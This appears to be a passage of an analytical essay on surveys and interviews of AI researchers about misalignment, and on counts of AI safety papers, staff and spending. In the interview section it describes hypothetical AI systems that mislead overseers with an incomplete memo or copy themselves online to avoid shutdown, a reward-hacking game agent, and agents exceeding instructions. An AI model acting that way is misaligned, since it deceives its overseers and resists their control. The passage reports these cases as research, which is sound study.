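The same 103 people were also asked whether an AI system capable of improving itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible, which is about 65 people. Only 20.4% of the 103 named misalignment as the main danger, so at least 44 of those 65 must have named something else. Some may have been thinking of what criminals or governments could do with such a system.

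### Naming one danger and rating several

AI Impacts lists eleven scenarios and asks how much concern each deserves over the next thirty years, so a respondent can give all of them the highest rating. In 2023, at least a third of respondents considered each scenario worthy of substantial or extreme concern. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports that year's figures as 86% for false information, 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian misuse and 71% for economic inequality. The 2024 results were similar, with 83% for false information.

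Since 83% of researchers were seriously concerned about false information and 46% about powerful AI with badly set goals, at least 29% were seriously concerned about both. So most of those who worried about badly set goals also worried about false information, and many of them would presumably have named false information if they could name only one risk.

| Survey | What respondents did | Misuse or false information | Closest answer to misalignment |
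|---|---|---|---|
| UCL, summer 2024 | Wrote down one worry | Malicious use, 10.6% | Alignment and control, 4.0% |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | Chose the greatest risk of the next ten years | Malicious use, 37.9% | Misalignment, 20.4% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Rated each scenario over thirty years | False information, 83% | Badly set goals, 46% |

Suppose that 100 researchers all rate their concern about false information at 9 out of 10 and their concern about misaligned AI at 8. All 100 would show up as very concerned about misalignment in a survey that had them rate each danger, but none would mention it if asked only for their main worry, and both results would be accurate.

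The effect also shows up within a single study, where the same experts ranked risks differently when they had to choose their top concerns. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 272 experts assess 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that dangerous capabilities came first when the experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that only 21.6% named dangerous capabilities among their top three concerns, behind weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). The panel included policy advisers and other specialists besides AI researchers, so its rankings may not match those of AI researchers alone.

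The 46% is also close to the 54% who rated Russell's problem at least very important in 2023, after reading his argument for it. The scales differ, and importance is not the same as concern. But if reading Russell's argument had produced most of the agreement, we would expect a much lower figure when researchers see only a short description of the danger.

Estimates of the probability of catastrophe are harder to reconcile with the UCL answers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 51% of AI Impacts' respondents in December 2024 gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 26% gave at least a 25% chance. It would be strange for someone who thinks these outcomes are that likely to worry more about fake videos.

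Researchers may not hold their probability estimates firmly. People asked for a number will give one, and some may write 10% when they mean that the outcome is unlikely but they aren't sure. O'Donovan and colleagues take roughly this view, and argue that asking researchers for probabilities hides how uncertain they are. But the written worries may not be firmly held either. A busy person who sees an empty box is likely to type whatever comes to mind first, often something from the news or from her own work. Worry also tracks expected harm only loosely, and many people worry more about a grant application than about heart disease. The two surveys sampled different people, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributes, but the UCL result is a good reason not to treat the 10% estimates as firm beliefs.

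### Wanting safety research for other reasons

Few researchers name alignment as their chief worry, which is consistent with the 72% who wanted safety research to have more priority in 2024, because safety research also covers other risks. A researcher who fears malicious use may want more work on stopping language models from helping people design pathogens. The 3.8% who told the UCL team that AI systems are "black boxes" have reason to support interpretability research, and the 4.0% who complained of errors and other performance limits have reason to support work on reliability. Safety research has much less to offer people who worry most about hype, and it would help those who worry about jobs only if it included policy research on employment.

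However, the meaning of "AI safety" may be narrowing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says a circle of nonprofits that mainly fear existential risks has nearly monopolized the term. A respondent who associates it with those risks might think research on disinformation doesn't count, even after seeing AI Impacts' broader definition.

A survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, found broad support for safety in a looser sense. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of the 475 respondents prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit.

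This is weak evidence about alignment, because an engineer who wants safer medical software would also choose the first answer. So might someone who thinks direct pursuit of general intelligence is a waste of time. In the same survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence, so at least 53% must have both thought this and preferred acceptable risk. The question also didn't cover research spending. But the answers suggest that most researchers care about limiting the risks of AI even when nobody has described a catastrophe to them.

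People can support safety research without being pessimistic about AI. In the UCL survey, 87% thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks. In 2023, AI Impacts found that 68% thought machines that surpass people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

### Present harms against alignment

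O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their results that policymakers and researchers should work together on risks that already concern the public, rather than speculate about future ones.

Their case rests on more than the 3%. They also showed respondents a list of possible harms from a survey of the British public, and the researchers chose the same top three as the public, all of which already have victims: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. A large majority of the researchers also worried that AI would hurt some members of the public more than others, and the people it hurts often have little influence over the companies that build it. People can also check whether research on present harms works. A team that builds a detector for cloned voices can count the frauds it catches, while a team working on superintelligence has to test its ideas on weaker systems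 and hope the results carry over.

Heidy Khlaaf, a researcher at the AI Now Institute who used to work on safety at OpenAI, makes a similar argument about evidence. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* relays her comments to WIRED that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers need rigorous evaluation. Her main example is the use of AI models in nuclear operations, where unreliable systems could cause catastrophic failures. She wants researchers to start from existing systems and faults they can demonstrate, including those that could cause large-scale harm.

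The case for *added* effort also depends on showing that a subject is neglected. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* argues that governments often react quickly to cybersecurity and national security risks but treat fairness, transparency and effects on workers with far less urgency. O'Donovan and colleagues think the field of AI safety has favoured existential and speculative risks. If they are right, extra funding may do more good on the neglected subjects. Researchers who study those subjects may also be underrepresented in surveys. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that AI Impacts' list of top venues left out the leading ones for AI ethics.

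This is a serious case, but the survey results support it less than they seem to. Nurses asked for their single biggest worry about their hospital would probably name staffing rather than fire, but they would still want sprinklers. The number of people who name a danger first is weak evidence of how much more research it needs, because that also depends on how much research it already gets and whether research would help. Several of the leading worries in the UCL survey may need laws or police work more than research. Requiring measured evidence also works badly for disasters that nobody could recover from, because the measurement would come too late. Critics of alignment research can reply that dropping this requirement makes it easy to raise money for any frightening story, so its supporters still need evidence from existing systems that the danger is plausible.

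Some people think the choice is unnecessary because one research programme can serve both aims. MIT FutureTech's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) gives this view some support, noting that capabilities such as autonomy and persuasion could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or the centralization of power. Testing whether a model can break into a bank's network is useful whether a thief is instructing the model or the model is pursuing its own goal. Better tools for seeing how a model reaches its decisions could expose discrimination against job applicants and might also expose deception.

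One person can also hold both kinds of concern. Mediafax reports that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns about the concentration of technological power and also wants to slow the most advanced systems so that society has time to prepare safeguards. Members of the MIT panel likewise put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for dangerous capabilities, and also above 10% for inequality and unemployment, even if organizations adopted cost-effective precautions. Their definition of catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion, so it covered events far less severe than extinction.

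But research on present harms overlaps only partly with work on misaligned AI. A model that faithfully carries out its operator's wishes would also help a fraudster. Engineers can train it to refuse fraudsters, but a company could still use it to replace staff, and a more reliable model makes that easier. Some research on present harms, such as work on who should own training data or how to compensate people after an unfair decision, also has little to do with misalignment. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not reduce the public's worry about immediate harms, so the two concerns may not compete much for attention. They can still compete for money, as when a university department with one vacancy has to choose between a researcher who studies biased lending software and one who studies deception in language models.

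## The interviews with 97 researchers about working on alignment

The surveys asked researchers what society should do about AI safety, but not whether they would work on it themselves. Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers at length and asked more than half of them that question. Three of the 97 already worked on alignment, 13 were interested and 35 were not. Months later, 12 people said the interview had led them to do something new at work, but none of them had expressed an interest in alignment research.

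### How Gates chose and questioned the researchers

*Interviews*, the study's index page, says that 92 of the 97 researchers were chosen at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. According to Gates's *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, the other five were mostly senior people at particular organizations, and had thought about alignment more than most researchers. Of all 97, 90% were men, 68% worked only in academia and 38 were PhD students.

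The invitation described a study of productive AI researchers' views on AI and the future of the field. It offered payment and did not mention safety. Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the people contacted replied, so 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 invitations. Gates thinks this favoured friendly, sociable people who had spare time and wanted to help or wanted the money. The neutral wording should have kept the study from attracting mostly people already worried about AI. But people who agree to an hour on Zoom with a stranger may also be more likely than most to say "maybe" when the interviewer suggests a new research topic.

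The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in February and early March 2022. Gates first asked what people found most exciting and most worrying about AI, then asked about the world in 50 years and when, if ever, AI would be capable enough to do a chief executive's job. Gates next introduced the alignment problem with an example in which someone tells an AI chief executive to maximize profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but nobody knows how to express all of that in mathematics. Gates then asked for opinions on the argument that highly intelligent systems will "fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.

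The interviewer next raised instrumental incentives, an idea much like instrumental convergence in Field's survey. In the example, the AI chief executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it gives them a one-page memo that leaves some information out. If there was time, the interviewer later asked about policy, colleagues and doing alignment research.

Unlike AI Impacts' respondents, these researchers could object to the arguments, but Gates often answered their objections. When people said they could physically stop a dangerous AI, Gates replied that a system that reasons as well as a person might expect this and copy itself to the internet first. The researchers therefore gave their answers while debating an interviewer who believed the arguments.

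### How many accepted the arguments

Sam Huang did most of the work of tagging the answers, and Maheen Shermohammed analysed them, according to *“AI Risk Discussions” website*. Huang did not work blind, and Gates corrected some tags but did not check them all. If a researcher called an argument valid at any point, the analysis counted that person as accepting it, whatever else they said. This rule makes a large difference:

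| | Alignment problem | Instrumental incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Gave some answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called the argument valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Must have said both | at least 18 | at least 15 |
| Share accepting it, under the rule used | 58% | 60% |
| Share accepting it, if one "invalid" counts as rejection | at most 39% | at most 44% |

A majority accepted each argument under one rule and a minority did under the other, so many people evidently changed their position or had mixed views. The same thing happened with forecasts. Nine of the 30 people who said at some point that general AI would never arrive also gave a date for it. Because Gates argued back, counting everyone who accepted an argument at any point probably overstates agreement. A researcher who resisted for ten minutes and then conceded once, perhaps out of politeness, counts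 as accepting the argument.

People who rejected the alignment argument often said that normal progress would solve the problem, that engineers would test systems before releasing them, or that nobody would design an objective so badly. Others pointed out that people have alignment problems too. Gates answered that most people have little power over others, and that people resemble one another far more than an AI system has to resemble them. This reply is reasonable if the AI is very powerful, which some interviewees doubted.

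About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment, though they could not necessarily define either term. Just over half of those who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument for it on first hearing, compared with a little under two thirds of those who had heard of it. Familiarity was also associated with slightly more agreement in Field's survey.

Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* also reports more sympathy for the arguments among leading researchers, but this result could easily be due to chance. People who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities, with a correlation of 0.37. If the link is real, it matters because leading researchers influence what others work on. It was the strongest of 17 statistically significant correlations, but the analysis tested about 370, comparing about 31 personal characteristics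 with 12 answers. Chance alone would produce about 19 significant correlations among that many.

### Who would work on it

The question about doing alignment research produced 51 answers that Shermohammed could sort into three groups. The published percentages make it possible to work out how these people had responded to the alignment argument:

| View of the alignment argument | Already working on it | Interested | Not interested | Not asked, or no clear answer |
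|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called it valid at some point | 3 | 9 | 25 | 18 |
| Never called it valid | 0 | 4 | 9 | 27 |
| No view recorded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 3 | 13 | 35 | 46 |

Of the 37 people who accepted the argument and gave a clear answer about their own work, 25 (68%) did not want to work on the problem. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that researchers can accept the case for alignment research and still decline to do it.

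Among those who gave a clear answer about their interest in working on the problem, 32% of the people who accepted the argument were interested or already working on it, compared with 31% of those who did not. However, Gates tended to skip the question when people seemed unconvinced, to avoid frustrating them. The 13 sceptics who answered were probably more receptive than the 27 who didn't, so a full set of answers would probably show some difference.

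For the same reason, the share of researchers who might take up alignment is hard to estimate. The 13 interested people are 25% of those who gave a clear answer, but 13% of all 97. If few of the people Gates didn't ask would have been interested, the lower figure is more accurate.

Having heard of alignment seems to make little difference to researchers' interest in working on it. Among those who gave a clear answer, 36% of those who had heard of it were interested or already working on it, compared with 27% of those who had not. The first group must include all three people already working on alignment, and without them the share is 27% in both groups.

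Researchers' expectations about general AI may matter more. The three who already worked on alignment all expected general AI within 50 years, and interest was lower among those who expected it later. Nobody who ruled it out was interested, but only five of them gave an answer. Even if they had been as interested as everyone else, there would have been about a one in nine chance that all five said no.

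In the same year, AI Impacts found that 69% of authors from the same two conferences wanted safety research to have more priority. This figure is not directly comparable to the three people out of 97 who worked on alignment, because Gates asked about a narrower subject than AI Impacts did. At least 17 of the 97 listed interests such as robustness, interpretability, privacy or fairness, some of which would count as safety research under a broad definition. At least five of the 35 people in the "not interested" group had said yes but were describing safety work on present-day systems, so they were counted as a no.

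Gates asked 41 of the researchers how they would change their colleagues' attitudes. Eighteen said that colleagues should care more about ethics or safety, and ten would change nothing.

### Reasons for and against taking it up

Almost all of the 13 interested researchers said they would need to learn more about the problem, or have a more specific research question or some incentive to work on it. Many wanted to know which technical problems they could work on with the skills they already had.

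This supports an explanation that the AI Impacts surveys could only suggest, that researchers may consider a problem important but see no way to work on it. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* suggests that people asked about alignment research may have answered a narrower question, whether they had enough freedom to add a related project to their existing work. A PhD student who makes image-recognition models run faster on phones might find the argument convincing but have no idea what to do about it. If someone showed her that a compressed model can pursue a slightly different objective from the original, she would have an experiment to run.

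That post concludes that people who want to recruit researchers should bring them concrete problems close to their current work. This seems right for the 13, who said as much. It is less clear that it would bring in many of the others, because a well-chosen project doesn't address the objection of someone who thinks the work is somebody else's job.

The researchers who declined to work on alignment often said they had other priorities, interests and skills, or held positions that left no room for it. Some thought they were too far from the forefront of AI to be a good fit. Many interviewees also believed that the leading companies, governments or society at large were dealing with the problem, or would when it became necessary. Someone who believes this can accept the whole argument about alignment and feel no need to act on it. But this reasoning depends on how many others are working on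 the problem, which the interviewees may not have checked.

Another group wanted to see examples of alignment problems or instrumental incentives in current systems before working on them. Examples of the alignment problem already existed in early 2022. In a Stanford talk on the interviews, Gates described a boat-racing game in which the designers rewarded a program for points, so it circled in a corner collecting bonuses and never finished the race. But nobody could point to a system that had resisted being shut down, which Gates acknowledged in the talk and attributed to the systems of the time reasoning too poorly and working in settings that were too simple.

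In one published transcript, a researcher raised a reason to doubt the danger based on the models of the day. The researcher thought OpenAI's language model GPT-3 behaved like a crowd of different personalities, and asked how far this would interfere with "its ability to create and execute plans". In the discussion where Gates released the transcript, a reader replied that incoherence also makes a system less capable, so developers will probably remove it in the ordinary course of their work. The researcher's point was fair about GPT-3, but for this reason it may not apply to later systems.

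Some interviewees said that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates was quite sympathetic to this, because people who worried about alignment in the 1950s knew nothing of deep learning, the method behind today's AI, and could hardly have made much progress. Gates mainly disagreed about the timing. Waiting would make sense if general AI were 300 years away, but Gates thought it might be only 10 to 40 years away. Seven people similarly said they would need to know what type of AI was coming before they could work on making it safe.

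Seventeen researchers said that misuse of AI concerned them more than misalignment, and 11 said that general AI was less dangerous than other large-scale threats. Russia invaded Ukraine during the interview period, and several researchers mentioned it, so the second number might have been lower at another time.

### Five to six months later

On 29 July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. The other 11 had already agreed to the release of their transcripts, so Gates did not contact them again. Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new actions. With so few replies, sampling error gives the 15% figure a range of 7% to 22%.

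The 12 who said yes to the question about actions are the closest thing in these studies to a count of people who heard the arguments and then acted on them. Surprisingly, none of them were among the 13 researchers interested in working on alignment, 11 of whom answered the question and all said no. Seven of the 12 came from the 28 who had declined to work on alignment, and the other five had given no clear answer about working on it.

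Part of this could be luck. If both groups had been equally likely to act, all seven actions would have fallen among those who declined about 8% of the time. It may also reflect what people meant by an action. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* says it's hard to know what "a new action" was, and suggests it could include getting a colleague involved. A researcher who started testing her models more carefully could have said yes without doing any alignment research. Almost all of the 12 had never heard of alignment before the interview, so they may have had more to change than the others.

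Researchers' saying "I'm interested" in an interview poorly predicted what they did in the next few months. Gates had doubted at the time that the interested researchers would follow through. But five months is a short time for an academic, who may have to finish a thesis or a grant first, so some of them could have acted later.

The 51% is harder to interpret because the question did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved. Someone who came away more confident that the arguments were wrong could truthfully say yes. About 60% of those who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had. The sceptics may have learned more, or simply enjoyed the debate. What people said during the interview was more informative. Those who said then that they had changed their minds were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later, and none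 of the 19 who said they had not changed their minds reported a new action.

There was no comparison group, so some of these researchers might have tried something new at work anyway. New language and image models also appeared in April and May 2022, and a researcher who became more worried after seeing them might have partly credited the interview. Gates both conducted the interviews and asked the follow-up questions. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates compares the interviews to therapy and suspects that the relationship between the two people affects openness to discussion, apart from how persuasive the arguments are. The 95% reply rate is a good reason to trust that the sample is complete, but it also suggests that the researchers liked Gates, so some may have given favorable answers out of kindness.

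### What has changed since early 2022

Gates finished the interviews about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A researcher who said then that general AI would never come, or that it was too far off to work on, might answer differently now. But the share of researchers who wanted safety research to have higher priority hardly changed between 2022 and 2024, so we can't assume that many of the 35 who refused became interested because of ChatGPT.

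The 2026 incidents with autonomous AI agents are more relevant to the interviews, because some interviewees had asked for examples in current systems and now have cases to examine. They may still disagree about whether an agent that exceeds its instructions shows the incentive Gates described or an ordinary security failure, and the distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to study the behavior. An example changes little for the researchers who declined because they had other skills or another job to do. Gates could ask the same 35 people the same question again to find out how many would still decline.

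## How much AI research is devoted to safety

In 2025, about 6% of papers at leading AI conferences were on safety under a fairly narrow definition, up from 0.5% in 2020. Under a much wider definition, safety made up about 3% of all AI research articles published in English from 2019 to 2024. Counts of the people working on safety are rougher, and spending is even harder to measure because AI companies generally don't say how they divide their research budgets.

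### Safety papers at ten conferences

Silva collected 69,344 main-track papers from 2020 to 2025 and dropped 54 without usable abstracts. Of the rest, 76% came from four machine learning conferences, 21% from three conferences on natural language processing (how computers handle human language) and 2.5% from three on ethics and society.

Language models sorted the papers in two stages. In the first, a model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or everything else. Safety meant research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control or catastrophe. In uncertain cases, the model had to favour safety or ethics. This stage identified 3,172 possible safety papers.

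In the second stage, another model rated whether safety was each paper's main goal, one of two equal goals, or a side note. Silva dropped the papers where it was a side note, which left 2,182. This would keep a paper on training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb recipes, but exclude one on a faster training method that mentioned only in its last sentence that the method could also make safety training cheaper.

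| Year | All papers | Safety papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,946 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021–2022 | 16,935 | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 10,736 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 14,513 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 20,160 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Over the six years, safety made up similar shares of the papers at the ethics conferences (3.7%) and at the seven machine learning and language conferences (3.1%). In 2025 the share was about 6% at both. Silva emphasizes that 97% of the safety papers appeared at the machine learning and language conferences and only 63 at the ethics conferences, but the ethics conferences publish few papers overall.

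Safety and ethics together made up about 11% of papers at the language conferences and 6% at the machine learning conferences. Silva doesn't give separate totals for safety alone at these two groups of conferences.

The thirteenfold rise in the safety share depends heavily on the second stage of sorting. According to Silva, the share of papers that passed the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year, so the choice of stage doesn't affect the trend. It does affect the growth rate, because the gap is proportionally much larger when the share is small. Adding 1.5 points to each year gives 2.0% in 2020 and 7.9% in 2025, a fourfold rise.

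If those figures are right, about a quarter of the possible safety papers in 2020 treated safety as a real goal, compared with about four fifths in 2025. Researchers may have become more serious about safety, and they may also have learned to mention it more prominently in their abstracts as the subject became fashionable.

The rating of how central safety is to a paper is the least reliable part of the method. A second language model rated 85% of papers the same way, but most papers passed, so the two models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.46, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One of the researchers read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and thought the first model's rating was right for 29. Safety research clearly grew faster than the rest of the field, but how much faster is uncertain.

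### What the safety papers are about

Three subjects account for 72% of the safety papers: interpretability (35%), red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults (19%), and alignment training (18%). Much of the public debate about AI is on other subjects, which few papers cover. Over six years, the ten conferences published 14 papers mainly about AI systems that scheme or deceive, 11 on testing for dangerous capabilities, two on control (keeping a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned) and one on biological risks. These 28 papers are 0.04% of all the papers the conferences published.

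That figure probably understates the amount of work on these dangers. Silva counts each paper under only one main subject, so a method for reading a model's internal states is filed under interpretability even though it might help detect deception. Silva also left out workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the conferences' separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where many tests of dangerous capabilities could appear.

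The mix of subjects has changed as well. Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacks, defences and methods for constraining models grew. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, fell from 18% to 0.6%. Its share fell because other subjects grew, while the number of agent foundations papers barely changed, from six of 34 in 2020 to about eight of 1,282 in 2025.

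Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva mainly argues that a field claiming to protect humanity has left these harms out. Silva acknowledges that part of the difference comes from the sorting rules, which place most work on social bias under ethics. But the count of abstracts that mention race depends less directly on those rules, since a paper on jailbreaking a chatbot could still say whom the chatbot harms.

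Silva's ethics category also includes 187 papers on misinformation and public discourse. Misinformation was a common worry in the UCL survey, so the safety count leaves out some work that researchers may mean when they ask for more safety research.

### Safety in all English-language AI research

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searches a database of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles for AI safety research. It deliberately defines the field broadly, as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment and testing. ETO doesn't count most research on privacy, and it is less likely to count work on public policy.

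To apply this definition, the centre's staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, and kept those whose flags were correct at least 74% of the time. It used the rules to label a larger set of articles, trained a classifier on those labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in the database.

ETO's first analysis, *The state of global AI safety research* (2024), found that 2% of AI research was about safety. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025) again put the share at about 2%, although the number of safety articles had risen from about 30,000 to 45,000. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) updated the data by another year but did not give a new share.

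The tables behind that update provide enough data to estimate safety's share of AI research. ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. It lists 459,932 AI articles with a Chinese author, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.84 million AI articles overall. Safety articles are therefore about 3% of AI articles.

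| Period | Safety articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% |

Some of the increase from 2% to 3% may come from rounding and from changes to the database. The earlier figures imply at least 1.8 million AI articles for 2018–2023, and the total for the later period is hardly higher, even though AI research grew a lot in between. But within the latest data, safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole. From 2019 to 2024, the number of safety articles in the United States increased by 66% and the number of all AI articles by 35%. In China, the increases were 365% and 119%.

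Safety makes up 4.5% of AI articles with an American author and 3.9% of those with a German author, but only 1.5% of those with a Chinese author. The Chinese figure is especially uncertain because ETO leaves out articles that have neither a title nor an abstract in English.

### Why the two estimates differ

ETO's share is smaller than Silva's, despite its wider definition, mostly because the two figures cover different years. Silva's 6.4% is for 2025 alone, and ETO's data stop at 2024. Over 2020–2024, safety made up 1.8% of papers at Silva's ten conferences, below ETO's 3%.

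As expected, the narrow definition gives the lower figure when we compare similar years. But ETO's 3% is not much higher, even though ETO counts much more research as safety, partly because it compares safety with a much larger body of research. About 10% of the English-language AI articles in its database have a medical application, for example. A hospital team that uses standard software to find tumours in scans adds to ETO's total but would rarely publish at NeurIPS. Researchers at leading conferences more often work on AI methods themselves, so more of them can study how those methods fail.

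Silva's figure is better for comparison with the AI Impacts surveys because it covers four of the six venues whose authors AI Impacts invites. ETO's figure is more informative about AI research as a whole.

### What a wider definition does to the share

Silva's counts also show how much the total depends on the definition of safety research. In 2025 the ten conferences published 1,282 safety papers and 1,213 ethics papers. Counting research on discrimination, privacy and misinformation as safety research would nearly double the safety total, to 2,495.

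| Definition | 2020 | 2025 | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva's safety class | 34 papers, 0.5% | 1,282 papers, 6.4% | 13-fold |
| Safety and ethics together | 352 papers, 5.1% | 2,495 papers, 12.4% | 2.4-fold |

The wider definition nearly doubles the share in 2025, but it makes the growth look much less dramatic because ethics was already well established in 2020. The narrow definition therefore suits both people who want to say that safety research is booming and people who want to say that it is tiny.

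Counting reliability research as safety would raise the share again. Silva doesn't give the size of the reliability class, but it includes about 580 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety. Silva's rules moved about 180 more of their safety papers to ethics and 600 to general machine learning. The last group includes work on "conservative" reinforcement learning, which teaches a program to act cautiously where it has little data.

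### How many people work on safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), the most recent count of the whole field, estimates that there are about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. In 2022, McAleese estimated 300 in technical work and 100 in non-technical work.

McAleese used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, then visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. The technical list has 70 entries and 645 people, of whom 620 worked at organizations that were still active. Apart Research is listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, but correcting this would make little difference.

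A larger problem, raised by one reader, is that the method counts only people at AI safety organizations and misses the many others who study safety in ordinary university departments. McAleese agreed, and gave the example of a language model researcher who would not be counted even though she spends part of her time on new alignment methods and the rest measuring models' performance.

The number of conference papers supports this objection. Silva found 1,282 safety papers at just ten conferences in 2025. If the 620 people had led all of them, each would have averaged about two accepted papers that year, yet many of the 620 test models for companies or governments and may rarely write conference papers. People McAleese didn't count must therefore have produced a good part of the published research.

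Figures for the largest companies also vary widely. McAleese lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. But Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI that about 200 people work on safety at the company (Lopatto and Field, 2026). His account covered teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, write the specification for the model's behaviour and carry out investigations, as well as the alignment team. Replacing 15 with 200 would raise McAleese's technical total from 620 to 805.

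Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated how many people work on safety at the leading AI companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the column put the number at about 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. That is more than four times as many people as McAleese counted working on technical safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

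The 3.4% is a share of all employees, including salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of the 11,000 were researchers and engineers, and all the safety staff were among them, the share would be 6.8%. A share of the whole field is even harder to define. McAleese's 620 people are about 3% of the roughly 20,000 authors AI Impacts emailed for its 2024 survey, but 0.4% of the 165,000 the UCL team drew its sample from.

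It is also unclear whether safety staff are a growing share of the field. In McAleese's model, their number grows by 21% a year. In the LessWrong discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a reader estimated that capabilities research was growing by 30 to 40% a year, based on hiring at AI companies and the number of machine learning papers. If both rates held for five years, the share of the field's staff who work on safety would fall by about 40%. Yet safety's share of conference papers rose more than fourfold between 2023 and 2025. The most likely explanation is that researchers outside the safety organizations wrote many of the new papers, although some may have described work they would have done anyway as safety research.

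### Money and computing power

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications at the time were about safety.

The target covers ethics as well, so the fairest paper count to compare it with is Silva's combined share, which was 12.4% in 2025. That share would have to rise to 2.7 times as much to reach a third. But a share of papers can be a poor guide to a share of money. Suppose a company spends $80 million on training one new model and $20 million on nine safety projects, and each of the ten projects produces one paper. Safety then accounts for 90% of its papers and 20% of its spending. The two shares would be much closer at a university,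 where salaries make up most of the cost of both kinds of research.

A company could also reach a third of its budget more easily by counting more of its existing work as safety. Engineers have to test a product before releasing it anyway, and making a chatbot follow instructions is useful for both customers and safety. A company could relabel much of this work as safety spending without changing what anyone does, so the target would need a definition of safety work and someone outside the company to apply it.

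OpenAI made a narrower promise in July 2023, pledging 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. A new "superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike was to do the work, but both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

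Even if the team had not collapsed, people could have disagreed about whether OpenAI was keeping its pledge. The pledge applied to the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, and AI companies have expanded quickly since. A company that promises alignment 20 of its 100 units of computing power and then grows to 1,000 units can keep its promise while giving alignment 2% of its total. The pledge also set no amount for the first year, so outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI was behind schedule.

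Computing power would be a good measure of safety research at large companies, because so much of their research depends on it. But outsiders can check a company's pledge to devote computing power to safety only if the company publishes how much it uses and for what.

### What the counts miss

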